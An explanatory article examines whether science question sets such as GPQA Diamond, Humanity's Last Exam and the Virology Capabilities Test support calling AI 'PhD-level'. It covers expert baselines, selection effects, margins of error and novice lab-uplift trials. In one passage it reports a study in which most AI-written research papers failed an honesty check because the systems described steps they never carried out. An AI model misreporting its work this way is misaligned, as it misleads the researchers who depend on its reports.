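# Can Knowledge Benchmarks Show That AI Matches PhD-Level Experts, and What Would It Mean If AI Helped Non-Experts in the Laboratory?

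## What does it mean to call an AI system "PhD-level"?

AI developers, journalists and government testers call an AI system "PhD-level" when it answers difficult science questions at least as well as people with doctorates do. The phrase caught on in 2024, when the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT began to match specialists on question sets. Evaluators use these fixed collections of questions with known answers to score AI systems and sometimes people. The phrase has since appeared in product launches and government risk assessments.

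If high benchmark scores mean that AI systems can do a scientist's work, research should speed up a great deal. If they mean that an AI system can coach an untrained person through laboratory work, skills that used to take years of training become available to nearly anyone, including a few people who would use them to do harm. That worry is strongest in biology, and most of the careful studies were funded because of it.

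### Who has made the claim

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model in September 2024, supported the claim with a benchmark score. It said that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy on a benchmark of physics, biology, and chemistry problems." The benchmark was GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote so that a web search would not give the answers away. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer the same questions, and o1 scored higher. OpenAI cautioned that o1 had done better only on some of the problems that someone with a doctorate should be able to solve, which did not make it "more capable than a PhD in all respects". Its accuracy also varied widely by subject. With one attempt per question, o1 got about 93% right in physics and 65% in chemistry.

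OpenAI's language was much looser by August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised users something like "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further at the press briefing. According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he said that using GPT-5 felt "like talking to an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert", and IEEE Spectrum reports that he offered the public a whole team of such experts in their pockets. The 2024 comparison had covered only three sciences. OpenAI's own launch page gives a result that is impressive but some way short of Altman's description. On an internal test of professional work from more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in roughly half of the cases.

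The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the source of the claim that most people now cite, "Models now outperform PhD-level experts". The claim covers answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures, and advising on experiments that have gone wrong. The Institute is a government body with no product to sell, and it wrote its own private questions, so its claim carries different weight from a developer's. A short companion post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, cautions that "knowledge alone is far from sufficient" for a model to match the help that PhD researchers give in a laboratory.

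The phrase is a little older than the scores. Golec (2024), in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, reported a talk at Dartmouth College in June 2024 in which Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, forecast PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks". The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* adds that she expected this in about a year and a half, and that she compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. At the GPT-5 briefing, Altman instead compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student. Because the two executives placed the same models at different levels, their comparisons were probably not based on any measurement. Within weeks of Murati's talk, a columnist in The Dartmouth (2024), the college's student newspaper, complained that her forecast seemed to amount to a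 better score on 448 multiple-choice questions.

OpenAI also didn't settle on which humans it meant. *A new series of reasoning models for solving hard problems* (2024), OpenAI's companion release to the o1 announcement, compares the model to PhD students, who don't yet have the degree.

Other developers have also used the phrase. In November 2025, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* cited two exam scores as evidence of the new model's "PhD-level reasoning": 91.9% on GPQA Diamond and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, another expert-written question set. Two months earlier, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had called such claims from competitors nonsense. "They're not PhD intelligences," he said of current systems, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He said they had some abilities at that level, but not in every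 area.

Meanwhile, the comparisons have become more ambitious. After GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team, said that the models had gone past "better than 90% of grad students" to the frontier of human ability. According to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, his evidence was again a GPQA score. In November 2026, Altman told an audience in Abu Dhabi that AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientists at the start of the year, but "now it's mostly smarter than them." The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026) also reports his claim that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The newspaper couldn't immediately verify this. If the claim is true, it is a quite different kind of evidence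 from an exam score.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a system "PhD-level" could mean any of these:

1. It knows what a specialist knows.
2. It reasons as well as a specialist on set problems.
3. It can do a specialist's research.
4. It can enable someone else to do a specialist's work.

Knowledge is the easiest to test, because examiners can give the system and some specialists the same questions under the same conditions and mark the answers. LLMs have a large advantage on such tests because their training covers far more text than anyone could read. Weil said that GPT-5.2 had taken in substantially every paper of the last thirty years. A human specialist knows one part of one field well, so a system trained on that much text should eventually outscore specialists on a broad test.

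Reasoning is harder to isolate, since a correct answer looks the same whether the solver worked it out or remembered it. A good test needs unpublished problems, preferably with marks for the working as well as the result. Wording the same problem in several ways also helps. This was part of Hassabis's complaint in 2025 that chatbots could get high-school maths, or even counting, wrong if the user phrased the question a certain way. OpenAI's carefully worded 2024 claim of proficiency at solving *some problems* covers only knowledge and reasoning.

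To test whether a system can do research, evaluators have to give it an unsolved problem, tools and time, and have specialists judge the results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried something close to this in 2026, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Ten specialists from US national laboratories set 15 open problems in areas such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, and nine AI systems worked on them with powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 papers they produced met all of the conditions. About 114 failed a check of scientific honesty, most often because the system had reported steps that it never carried out. The strongest system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge, which is a potential conflict of interest. Human scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research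 but agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

An episode from October 2025 shows how easily people mistake knowledge for research. Weil and other senior figures at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved mathematical problems. Mathematicians pointed out that the model had found solutions that other people had published in old papers, and the posts were removed. Finding a forgotten proof is still useful, and few people could do it as fast.

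Unlike the other claims, the claim about enabling others has to be tested by measuring people. In a trial, half of a group of people without the relevant training use the AI system and half use only the internet, and researchers compare how many in each half complete the task. A researcher writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes such a trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 beginners attempted basic laboratory tasks over eight weeks. OpenAI's o3 model had by then outscored 94% of virology experts on questions about problems in their own specialties. Even so, the beginners with AI were not significantly better at completing the core tasks from start to finish. OpenAI itself treated the claims separately in August 2025. On the page that promised a PhD-level friend, the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help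 a beginner cause severe biological harm, and that it was switching on safeguards as a precaution.

A system can meet one of the four without meeting the others, so one that can do research may still be unable to help a beginner. A well-illustrated manual can enable a great deal of skilled work, though it does no research. And a system with flawless knowledge may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask, or who can't tell when one instruction in forty is wrong.

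### What a doctorate certifies

Universities award a doctorate for a thesis, an original piece of research that specialists in the field read, question and can send back for revision. Many programmes, especially in the United States, also set exams, but students take these early, and passing only allows them to go on with their research. An AI system that gets the top score on a set of questions has done something like passing one of these exams very well.

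Claus Wilke, quoted at length in FlowingData's *PhD-level intelligence is a misnomer of AI marketing* (2025), thinks the phrase misidentifies what makes a doctorate difficult. He says a doctorate doesn't take exceptional intelligence. It takes tenacity, which a model has as long as someone pays to run it, and the ability to build up an accurate picture of a topic over time and cope with facts that almost nobody has encountered or written about. He judged that the models of 2025 lacked that ability. That judgment may soon be outdated, but his description of the degree will still apply. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity (2025), a blog about theoretical computer science, rated the models more highly but reached a similar conclusion. He considered the best models of the time as skilled as any PhD student over a very short stretch of work, but pointed out that the student then has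 to stay coherent on a few problems for several years.

Exams also differ from research in who prepares the question. The exam writer must already know the answer, or at least be able to check it, and has picked the question, decided that it has a solution and supplied the facts needed to solve it. A researcher has to do those last three tasks without help, and often discovers that the question was a bad one.

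Exam scores are mostly a good guide to a person's wider expertise. Somebody who can answer hard questions in organic chemistry has almost certainly spent years in a chemistry department and learned things there that no exam covers, such as how to handle glassware, when to distrust a result, and which problems are worth a year of work. An LLM learns the answers in a different way, so there's no reason to assume it also has these other abilities, and they have to be checked separately.

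### The written test and the practical test

Evaluators have names for these distinctions, and a driving licence illustrates several of them.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The written driving test has good construct validity as a test of the rules of the road. If someone called it a test of driving ability, it would have very little, and the fault would be theirs. Much of the dispute over "PhD-level" is similarly about whether the label describes what the tests measure.

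Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance on the real task. A written driving test involves no steering, but it has some predictive validity if people who score well on it go on to have fewer accidents. Finding out requires results from both the test and the real task. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* describes a partial attempt, in which more than 30 researchers wrote 1,125 questions based on 43 scenarios from actual research projects. It is partial because the models still answered questions rather than carrying out research. GPT-5 answered 86% of GPQA Diamond correctly, but only 60% to 75% of the new questions, depending on the field. Its scores on individual scenarios ranged from 85% for planning how to make a molecule to 23% for working out a molecule's structure from a type of laboratory measurement.

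R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, an account of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, reports that the best model of 2025 scored 93% on GPQA, compared with 81.2% for experts. On PaperArena, which tests work with scientific papers, the best AI set-up scored 38.8% and experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. Newer systems will have changed these numbers, but they show that the same generation of systems can be ahead of specialists on one test and far behind them on another. The GPQA score alone would not have predicted the PaperArena result.

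An expert baseline is the score of a recruited group of human specialists on the same questions as the AI system. For example, if a dozen driving instructors sat the written driving test without revising, their average score would be the baseline, and it would depend on which instructors took part.

A novice is a person with little or no training in the field. Studies differ on how much training a novice can have, just as definitions of a novice driver could differ on whether to include someone who had four lessons ten years ago.

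Cooking is a better comparison for laboratory work. A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle liquids, cells and other physical samples, and working in one differs from taking a science exam roughly as cooking differs from taking a quiz about food. A protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, is like a recipe. A good one helps a lot, but people can still fail while following it.

Finally, uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Suppose 30 of 100 first-time bakers produce a decent loaf using a cookbook, while 40 of another 100 do so with the same cookbook and a baker on the phone. The uplift from the baker is ten percentage points, not 40, because most of those who succeeded with the baker's help would have succeeded without it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies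 could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks with an LLM to consult. This is useful evidence, but measuring uplift also requires the success rate of similar novices who had no LLM.

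## How are expert-level science question sets built, and how do AI systems score on them?

Most claims that an AI system is "PhD-level" rest on GPQA, so it matters how its makers picked the questions. David Rein and seven colleagues published the set in November 2023, in *GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark*. They built it for a different purpose, to run experiments on how people might supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. For these experiments they needed questions with definite answers that a clever outsider couldn't check, and most of the design follows from that need.

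### GPQA and the Diamond rule

Rein's team hired 61 freelancers in biology, physics and chemistry who had doctorates or were working towards them. Each wrote four-option multiple-choice questions in their own speciality and explained the right answer. They aimed to write questions that a fellow specialist could answer but someone from outside the field could not, even with a search engine. Writers earned bonuses when specialist reviewers answered correctly and reviewers from outside the field did not.

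A specialist in the same field then attempted the question, read the writer's explanation and sent comments. The writer revised the question, and a second specialist, who had not seen the original, answered the revised version.

Three non-experts then tried each question. They came from a similarly highly educated pool but lacked expertise in the question's subject. A chemist, for example, might get a question on genetics. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants. According to Steel.dev, a site that publishes AI leaderboards, they had more than 30 minutes per question and got only 34% right. Random guessing among four options gives 25%.

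The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, a page documenting the Institute's own version of the test, includes an example from physics. The question asks which of four energy gaps, ranging from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts, would let someone clearly distinguish two energy levels. People who remember the relevant principle of quantum mechanics can answer it with about a line of arithmetic, while those who don't will struggle to know what to search for online.

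The full collection has 546 questions. Rein's team dropped those that seemed flawed or too easy based on the reviewers' answers, which left 448 in the main set. Diamond keeps only the 198 that met a stricter rule: both specialist reviewers had to answer correctly, and at least two of the three non-experts had to answer wrongly. A question could still qualify if a specialist answered wrongly but then clearly described the mistake or showed that they understood the writer's explanation.

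The selection rule for Diamond ensures only that its questions are hard for outsiders, and it excludes any question that both specialists got wrong. Diamond is therefore not necessarily the hardest part of GPQA, although people often call it that. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes it more carefully as a "higher-quality, challenging subset". Because the rule depends on the specialists' answers, it also affects any comparison with their scores.

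With only three non-experts per question, the filter also makes some mistakes. If all three have to guess, at least two of them will pick the right option about 16% of the time, and a question that can't be answered by searching will be thrown out. If a patient non-expert can find the answer online half the time, the question will pass the filter half the time. Some of the 198 questions are therefore probably easier to look up than the term "Google-proof" suggests, though nobody can say how many without retesting them on more people.

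The bigger issue is that this procedure mostly selects for background knowledge. A specialist differs from a bright outsider with half an hour mainly in knowing the vocabulary and standard results and having a sense of which principle applies. Most of that is in textbooks and papers, and LLMs are trained on so much text that a test of it is close to the best case for them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

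*Humanity's Last Exam* appeared in January 2025 because AI systems were scoring too high on older tests for those tests to measure much further improvement. The best models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, a popular set of questions on academic subjects. The new set's makers judged a question's difficulty by whether AI systems got it wrong, while Rein's team had judged it by whether people did.

The exam's organisers were the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a technology company. Together with the contributors, they describe how they collected the questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship to anyone whose question was accepted. Nearly 1,000 people from more than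 500 institutions contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees.

Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on several leading models. A question with a written answer went forward only if the models couldn't solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then helped contributors improve the questions, which produced around 6,000 candidates. After a second round of review, the organisers published 2,500 and held back a private set to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public one.

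The subjects range well beyond science. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions and biology and medicine 11%. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another asks for a translation of an inscription from a Roman tombstone. About three-quarters of the questions need a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options.

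GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. These scores don't measure how much of an expert's knowledge the models had. A professor would also have scored close to zero if the organisers had kept only the questions that professor got wrong. The organisers say the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the few correct answers to noise, since a model may miss a question on one attempt and get it on the next, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

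By the same reasoning, part of the later gains may not reflect improvement, because a new model that is no better than the old ones, only different, should get some questions right that they missed. This effect looks small, since Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam's release and scored 7.8%, about the same as o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%, and differences of that size most likely reflect real improvement on questions of this type.

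As a side effect, the multiple-choice rule favours trick questions, at least for the models of 2024. A model that knows nothing about a question should match random guessing over many tries, so a score below chance means either bad luck or an attractive wrong option. The rule also favours questions with a wrong official answer, because a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

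In April 2025, Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work. A typical question describes a problem with an experiment, often includes an image, and asks which of several statements are true. Virologists wrote the questions, drawing on experience that textbooks tend to leave out, and other virologists reviewed them. The full set is not public, partly because the subject is sensitive.

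The solver gets a mark only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. With five statements, there are 32 possible patterns of true and false, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on GPQA.

All-or-nothing scoring also gives no credit for partial knowledge. A solver who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time would get all five statements in a question right only 44% of the time (0.85⁵), if the errors are independent. OpenAI's o3, the model that outscored 94% of the virologists, got 43.8%. The number of statements varies between questions, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why comparing o3's score with a GPQA score of 90% doesn't mean that the model was half as good at virology.

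Of the three sets, this one comes closest to testing the knowledge a person needs in the laboratory. But someone else has already chosen the words and pictures that describe each problem, and the right diagnosis is among the answer choices.

### One checkable answer

All three tests require answers that a computer can mark, because automatic marking is cheap enough to run on every new model and two laboratories using the same questions should get the same result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a small AI model does the marking, which mostly involves recognising equivalent answers, such as a fraction and a decimal for the same number.

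The requirement also limits what can appear on the test. Humanity's Last Exam prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretations, and called for answers that specialists in the field would accept as unambiguous. This excludes any question on which specialists still disagree, and most research concerns such questions.

The marking also depends only on a model's final answer, not its reasoning. The organisers noticed models reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning and encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of options, which makes lucky answers less likely.

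Accuracy scores also treat a confident error and an "I don't know" alike. Humanity's Last Exam therefore asked each model how sure it was and compared its stated confidence with how often it was right. The typical gap was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o, which was almost always sure of its answers but almost always wrong. For GPT-5 it was 50 points, which is still very large. The headline score omits this gap, which may matter more than a few extra points of accuracy to a user who can't check the answers.

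The organisers write that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

### Scores since 2023

The table gives scores from GPQA's launch to the latest available, with each system's release date. "With tools" means the model could use aids such as web search or code while answering. The developer's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025).

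| Question set | System and release | Score, by who measured or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, main set | GPT-4, March 2023 | Rein and colleagues: 39% |
| GPQA Diamond | o1, September 2024 | OpenAI: 78% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI: 85.7%; Epoch AI: 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | OpenAI: 88.1%; UK AI Security Institute: 65.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Google: 91.9%; UK AI Security Institute: 92.9%; Epoch AI: 93% |
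| GPQA Diamond | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Anthropic, via Buntz: 87%; Epoch AI: 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | OpenAI: 92.4%; Epoch AI: 91% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | OpenAI: 93.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | OpenAI: 95.3%; Artificial Analysis: 95.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI: 96.0%; Artificial Analysis: 96.3% |
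| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI: 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5, August 2025 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI: 25.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Google: 37.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The Decoder, citing Artificial Analysis: 53.3%; OpenAI, with tools: 63.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, with tools: 57.2% |
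| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | OpenAI, with tools: 65.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | o3, April 2025 | Götting and colleagues: 43.8% |

Outside testers have mostly confirmed the GPQA scores that developers report for their own models. Epoch AI compared developers' figures for the top models with its own runs and found no significant differences. It also found no sign of a known trick it was partly looking for, in which a developer has the model answer each question many times and counts the most common answer. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives GPT-6 Astra 96.1% or 96.3% depending on the setting. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 96.0% and notes that its scores are the best at any level of effort.

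GPT-5.1 is the exception. OpenAI reports a score of 88.1%, while the UK AI Security Institute reports 65.2%, and a 23-point gap is far too large to be chance. OpenAI's score is for GPT-5.1 Thinking, which works through a problem at length before answering. The Institute probably ran the model with little or none of that reasoning, since GPT-5.1 finished its entire test in about two minutes, while Gemini 3 Pro took 70. If so, both scores are right, but the lower one badly understates what the model can do.

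Formatting can have a similar effect. Epoch AI gives no points on GPQA Diamond for a correct answer that isn't in the required form, so a weak model can score below random guessing.

GPQA Diamond is now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to separate them. GPT-6 Astra misses about eight questions, and the highest score Epoch AI lists is 97%, or about six missed. There is little reason to expect systems to answer all the remaining questions correctly, because some of the official answers may be wrong. Vals AI, another testing company, has archived its GPQA test.

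Newer models than these exist. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 to 17 November 2026. In late November, Artificial Analysis still had GPT-6 Astra at the top of its GPQA list. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the new Astra the best model in the world for scientists, citing one test of scientific work done on a computer and another in which models interpret biological data and run experiments on a simulated system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* similarly highlights Claude Fable 5.2's results in programming, business workflows and scientific computing. Even if these models can do better on GPQA, the 198-question test has almost no room left to measure the improvement.

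Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) leaves more room for improvement, but its best score has risen from under 10% to 65% in less than two years, partly because of tool use. Claude Fable 5 scored about ten points higher in OpenAI's with-tools comparison than in Artificial Analysis's run. Artificial Analysis has produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between knowledge and reasoning.

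### How large a lead has to be

On a test of 198 questions, each question is worth half a percentage point, and luck in the choice of questions matters. The usual way to measure that luck is to treat the 198 as a sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. For a model that gets a fraction *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 94%:

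√(0.94 × 0.06 / 198) ≈ 0.0169, or 1.69 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, about 3.3 points either way. A model that scores 94% could plausibly have scored anywhere from about 91% to 97% on a different 198 questions of the same kind. The UK AI Security Institute's run of Gemini 3 Pro has a published standard error of 1.8 points, which matches the formula.

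Every model in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. So GPT-6 Astra's first place on Diamond doesn't mean much.

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is not statistically significant, even when the two models are compared question by question. This method should be more precise than comparing their separate margins of error, because both models answer the same questions and an easy batch helps both. Astra scored 96.0% and Fable scored 93.7%, a difference of four or five questions. In the most favourable case for Astra, it got five questions right that Fable missed, and Fable got none right that Astra missed. If the models were equally good, each of those five questions could have gone either way, and all five would favour the same model one time in 16, which is more often than the usual significance threshold of one in 20.

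Six questions out of six would meet the standard, with a probability of one in 32. Two models therefore have to be at least three points apart on Diamond for a single run of each to separate them, and further apart if each gets some questions right that the other misses. In OpenAI's comparison, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, at the two ends of the range, are far enough apart that single runs could separate them. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions.

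The rise in scores from 39% to 96% is still many times larger than any sampling error, even allowing for the move from the main set to Diamond. The gap of about ten points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is also many times larger than any sampling error.

A longer test gives a more precise score. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. With tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, a difference too large to be due to chance. The two models ranked in the opposite order on Diamond.

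## Are the experts' scores a fair yardstick?

The experts' score on GPQA is 65%, 70%, 74% or 81%, depending on the source. All four figures are genuine, but they come from different people, questions and ways of counting mistakes, so the same model can score above the experts by one figure and below them by another.

### Four expert scores for one test

Three of the figures come from the specialists who reviewed questions for Rein's team. LabIndex, a website that catalogues AI benchmarks, lists their accuracy as 65% on the full collection, 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised, and 81.3% on Diamond alone.

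The 70% figure is the score of the people with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited in 2024. OpenAI announced only that o1 had surpassed them. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* quotes a report from the journal Nature that the recruits scored just under 70% on Diamond.

The 74% is an odd figure to compare a model's score with, because it counts a specialist's wrong answer as correct if the specialist recognizes the mistake after reading the explanation. Models aren't given that chance. The figure is more useful for judging the questions, since a specialist who admits a mistake is also confirming that the official answer is right.

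How o1 compares with the experts depends on which of its scores is used. OpenAI measured 77% with one attempt per question, while Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reports 73% from an independent run.

| Expert score | Whose answers | Was o1 above it? |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Rein's reviewers, full set | Yes |
| About 70% | OpenAI's recruits, Diamond | Yes |
| 74% | Rein's reviewers, full set, recognised mistakes discounted | Yes by OpenAI's score, no by Vals AI's |
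| 81% | Rein's reviewers, Diamond | No |

In Vals AI's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half a point below the 81.3% figure in early 2025, and o3 passed it that April with 84%. So models reached "expert level" on this test in either September 2024 or April 2025.

OpenAI's claim for o1 also depended heavily on physics, the model's best subject by far. In biology (69%) and chemistry (65%), o1 was at or below the experts' overall average. OpenAI didn't publish the experts' scores by subject, so the chemists may have struggled with the chemistry questions too.

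People often quote these figures for the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% as the expert score on Diamond, but that is the experts' score on the full set. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) compares GPT-4's 39% in 2023 with an "expert baseline of 70%" and GPT-5.2's 92%. GPT-4's score comes from the main set and GPT-5.2's from Diamond, and the baseline matches the score of the people OpenAI recruited a year after GPQA came out. The three scores therefore aren't directly comparable, though the models plainly improved a great deal in those two years.

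### Choosing the questions changes the scores

Diamond keeps a question only if at least two of the three non-experts got it wrong. This rule lowers the non-experts' score even if they are no worse at the questions it keeps than at those it drops.

Suppose three people who know nothing about the subject guess the answers to 64 four-option questions. On average, 27 of the questions will get no right answers, 27 will get one, nine will get two, and one will get three. Now keep only the questions with at most one right answer. That leaves 54 questions and 162 guesses, of which 27 are right:

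27 / 162 ≈ 16.7%

The guessers' true rate is 25%, and a fourth guesser would average 25% on the same 54 questions. The first three score lower only because the rule removed the questions that most of them guessed right. If each person has a chance *p* of getting any question right, their expected score on the kept questions is *p*/(1 + 2*p*). The non-experts got 34% on GPQA as a whole. If all the questions had been equally hard for them, their expected score on Diamond by this formula would be about 20%. Real questions vary in difficulty, and the rule tends to keep the harder ones, so part of any drop is due to real difficulty.

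Under the rule, at most one of the three non-experts got each Diamond question right, so their combined score on Diamond can't be higher than 33.3%. The 34% that Artificial Analysis gives is therefore misplaced and must come from the full set.

Selection pushes the specialists' score the other way. Vals AI describes Diamond as the questions that the expert reviewers answered correctly. Their score would be 100% if that were the only rule, but there was an exception for specialists who got a question wrong and then understood why. With two reviewers for each of the 198 questions, their score of 81.3% means that 322 of 396 answers were right. The 74 wrong answers were all on questions included through the exception. A stricter exception would have raised the experts' score and a looser one would have lowered it, even with no change in what the experts knew.

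Both effects widen the apparent gap between specialists and outsiders. It is 31 points on the full set and at least 48 on Diamond.

OpenAI's recruits had no part in choosing the questions, so their score is free of this problem. They scored 70%, compared with 81% for the earlier experts. A drop like this is to be expected when new people take a test whose questions were chosen partly because the earlier group answered them correctly. Less time or a poorer match between the recruits' fields and the questions could also explain it. In this respect 70% is the best available expert score for Diamond, but it is also the worst documented, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of recruits or the time and tools they had.

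### How the biology baselines were made

Each virologist who took the Virology Capabilities Test got questions in their own specialities, which addresses the objection that experts might be tested outside their fields. They still averaged only about 22%, while o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used this test and several others, reports that the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each one, and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues.

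The virologists' average of 22% understates their knowledge of virology because the marking is all-or-nothing. If each question has five statements and errors are independent, that average corresponds to judging about 74% of individual statements correctly, compared with about 85% for o3. The model is clearly ahead on either measure, but its lead is about 11 points on individual statements, whereas all-or-nothing marking makes its score double the virologists'.

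The UK AI Security Institute wrote two private question sets, Biology QA and Chemistry QA, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first passed the experts' score in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry later that year.

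The Institute's report states that the models now exceed its expert baseline "by up to 60%". This is a relative figure. Sixty per cent more than 38% is about 61%, so the best model in biology was 23 percentage points ahead of the experts and still lost nearly four marks in ten. (A reader who took it for percentage points would conclude that the model had an almost perfect score.)

The Institute also didn't require its experts to have doctorates. The baseline group consisted of people with doctorates in relevant subjects "or equivalent professionals", and the Institute's example of an equivalent is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person could know a lot about biological risks but very little about laboratory techniques. The Institute doesn't report what share of the group came from policy work. If the share was large, the headline about outperforming "PhD-level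 experts" somewhat overstates the models' performance.

Open-ended questions raise a further difficulty, because someone has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. At the Institute, a question writer prepares marking guidance and an LLM grades each answer against it, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. The sample instructions tell the grader to treat the guidance as exhaustive and to use nothing from outside it, so a specialist who gives a sound but unexpected answer could lose the mark. Length may matter too, since answers typically run from 100 to 400 words and a model can write 400 on every question without getting tired, which gives it more chances to mention the points in the guidance.

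The Institute checks for this kind of unfairness. Its staff compare the automatic grades with those of human specialists, typically on 50 answers from each new model, and look for bias against human writers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had found no sign of graders favouring their own output. These checks cover how the grader applies the guidance, but they don't show whether the guidance itself left out good answers.

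### What a fair comparison needs

A fair yardstick first requires testing enough experts. Suppose specialists' individual scores on a test typically vary by about 12 points around their average. With five specialists, the 95% margin of error on the average is about 15 points either way, so if they average 70%, the true average for their profession could easily be 60% or 80%. With 30 specialists, the margin shrinks to four or five points. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend calculating in advance how many experts are needed, based on the size of the difference the test is meant to detect.

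The experts also need to specialise in the subject being tested. Some biologists have never handled a virus, so a virology baseline drawn from them would be too low. Matching experts to questions can also favour the humans, though. GPQA's expert score is a composite in which chemists answered the chemistry questions, physicists the physics and biologists the biology, so it represents a hypothetical person with doctorates in all three. A chemist who took the whole test would be a non-expert on most of it, and non-experts scored 34%. The model has to answer every question, so it had broader knowledge than any single person well before it passed the composite score.

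Pay is hard to get right. The Institute tried a base rate per answer plus a bonus for each correct one, but when a question looked too hard, some people typed a short wrong answer and moved on. Each of those answers lowered the human score without measuring what the person knew. The Institute now prefers people it has worked with for a long time, and for large experiments it asks colleagues how they would cheat the payment scheme.

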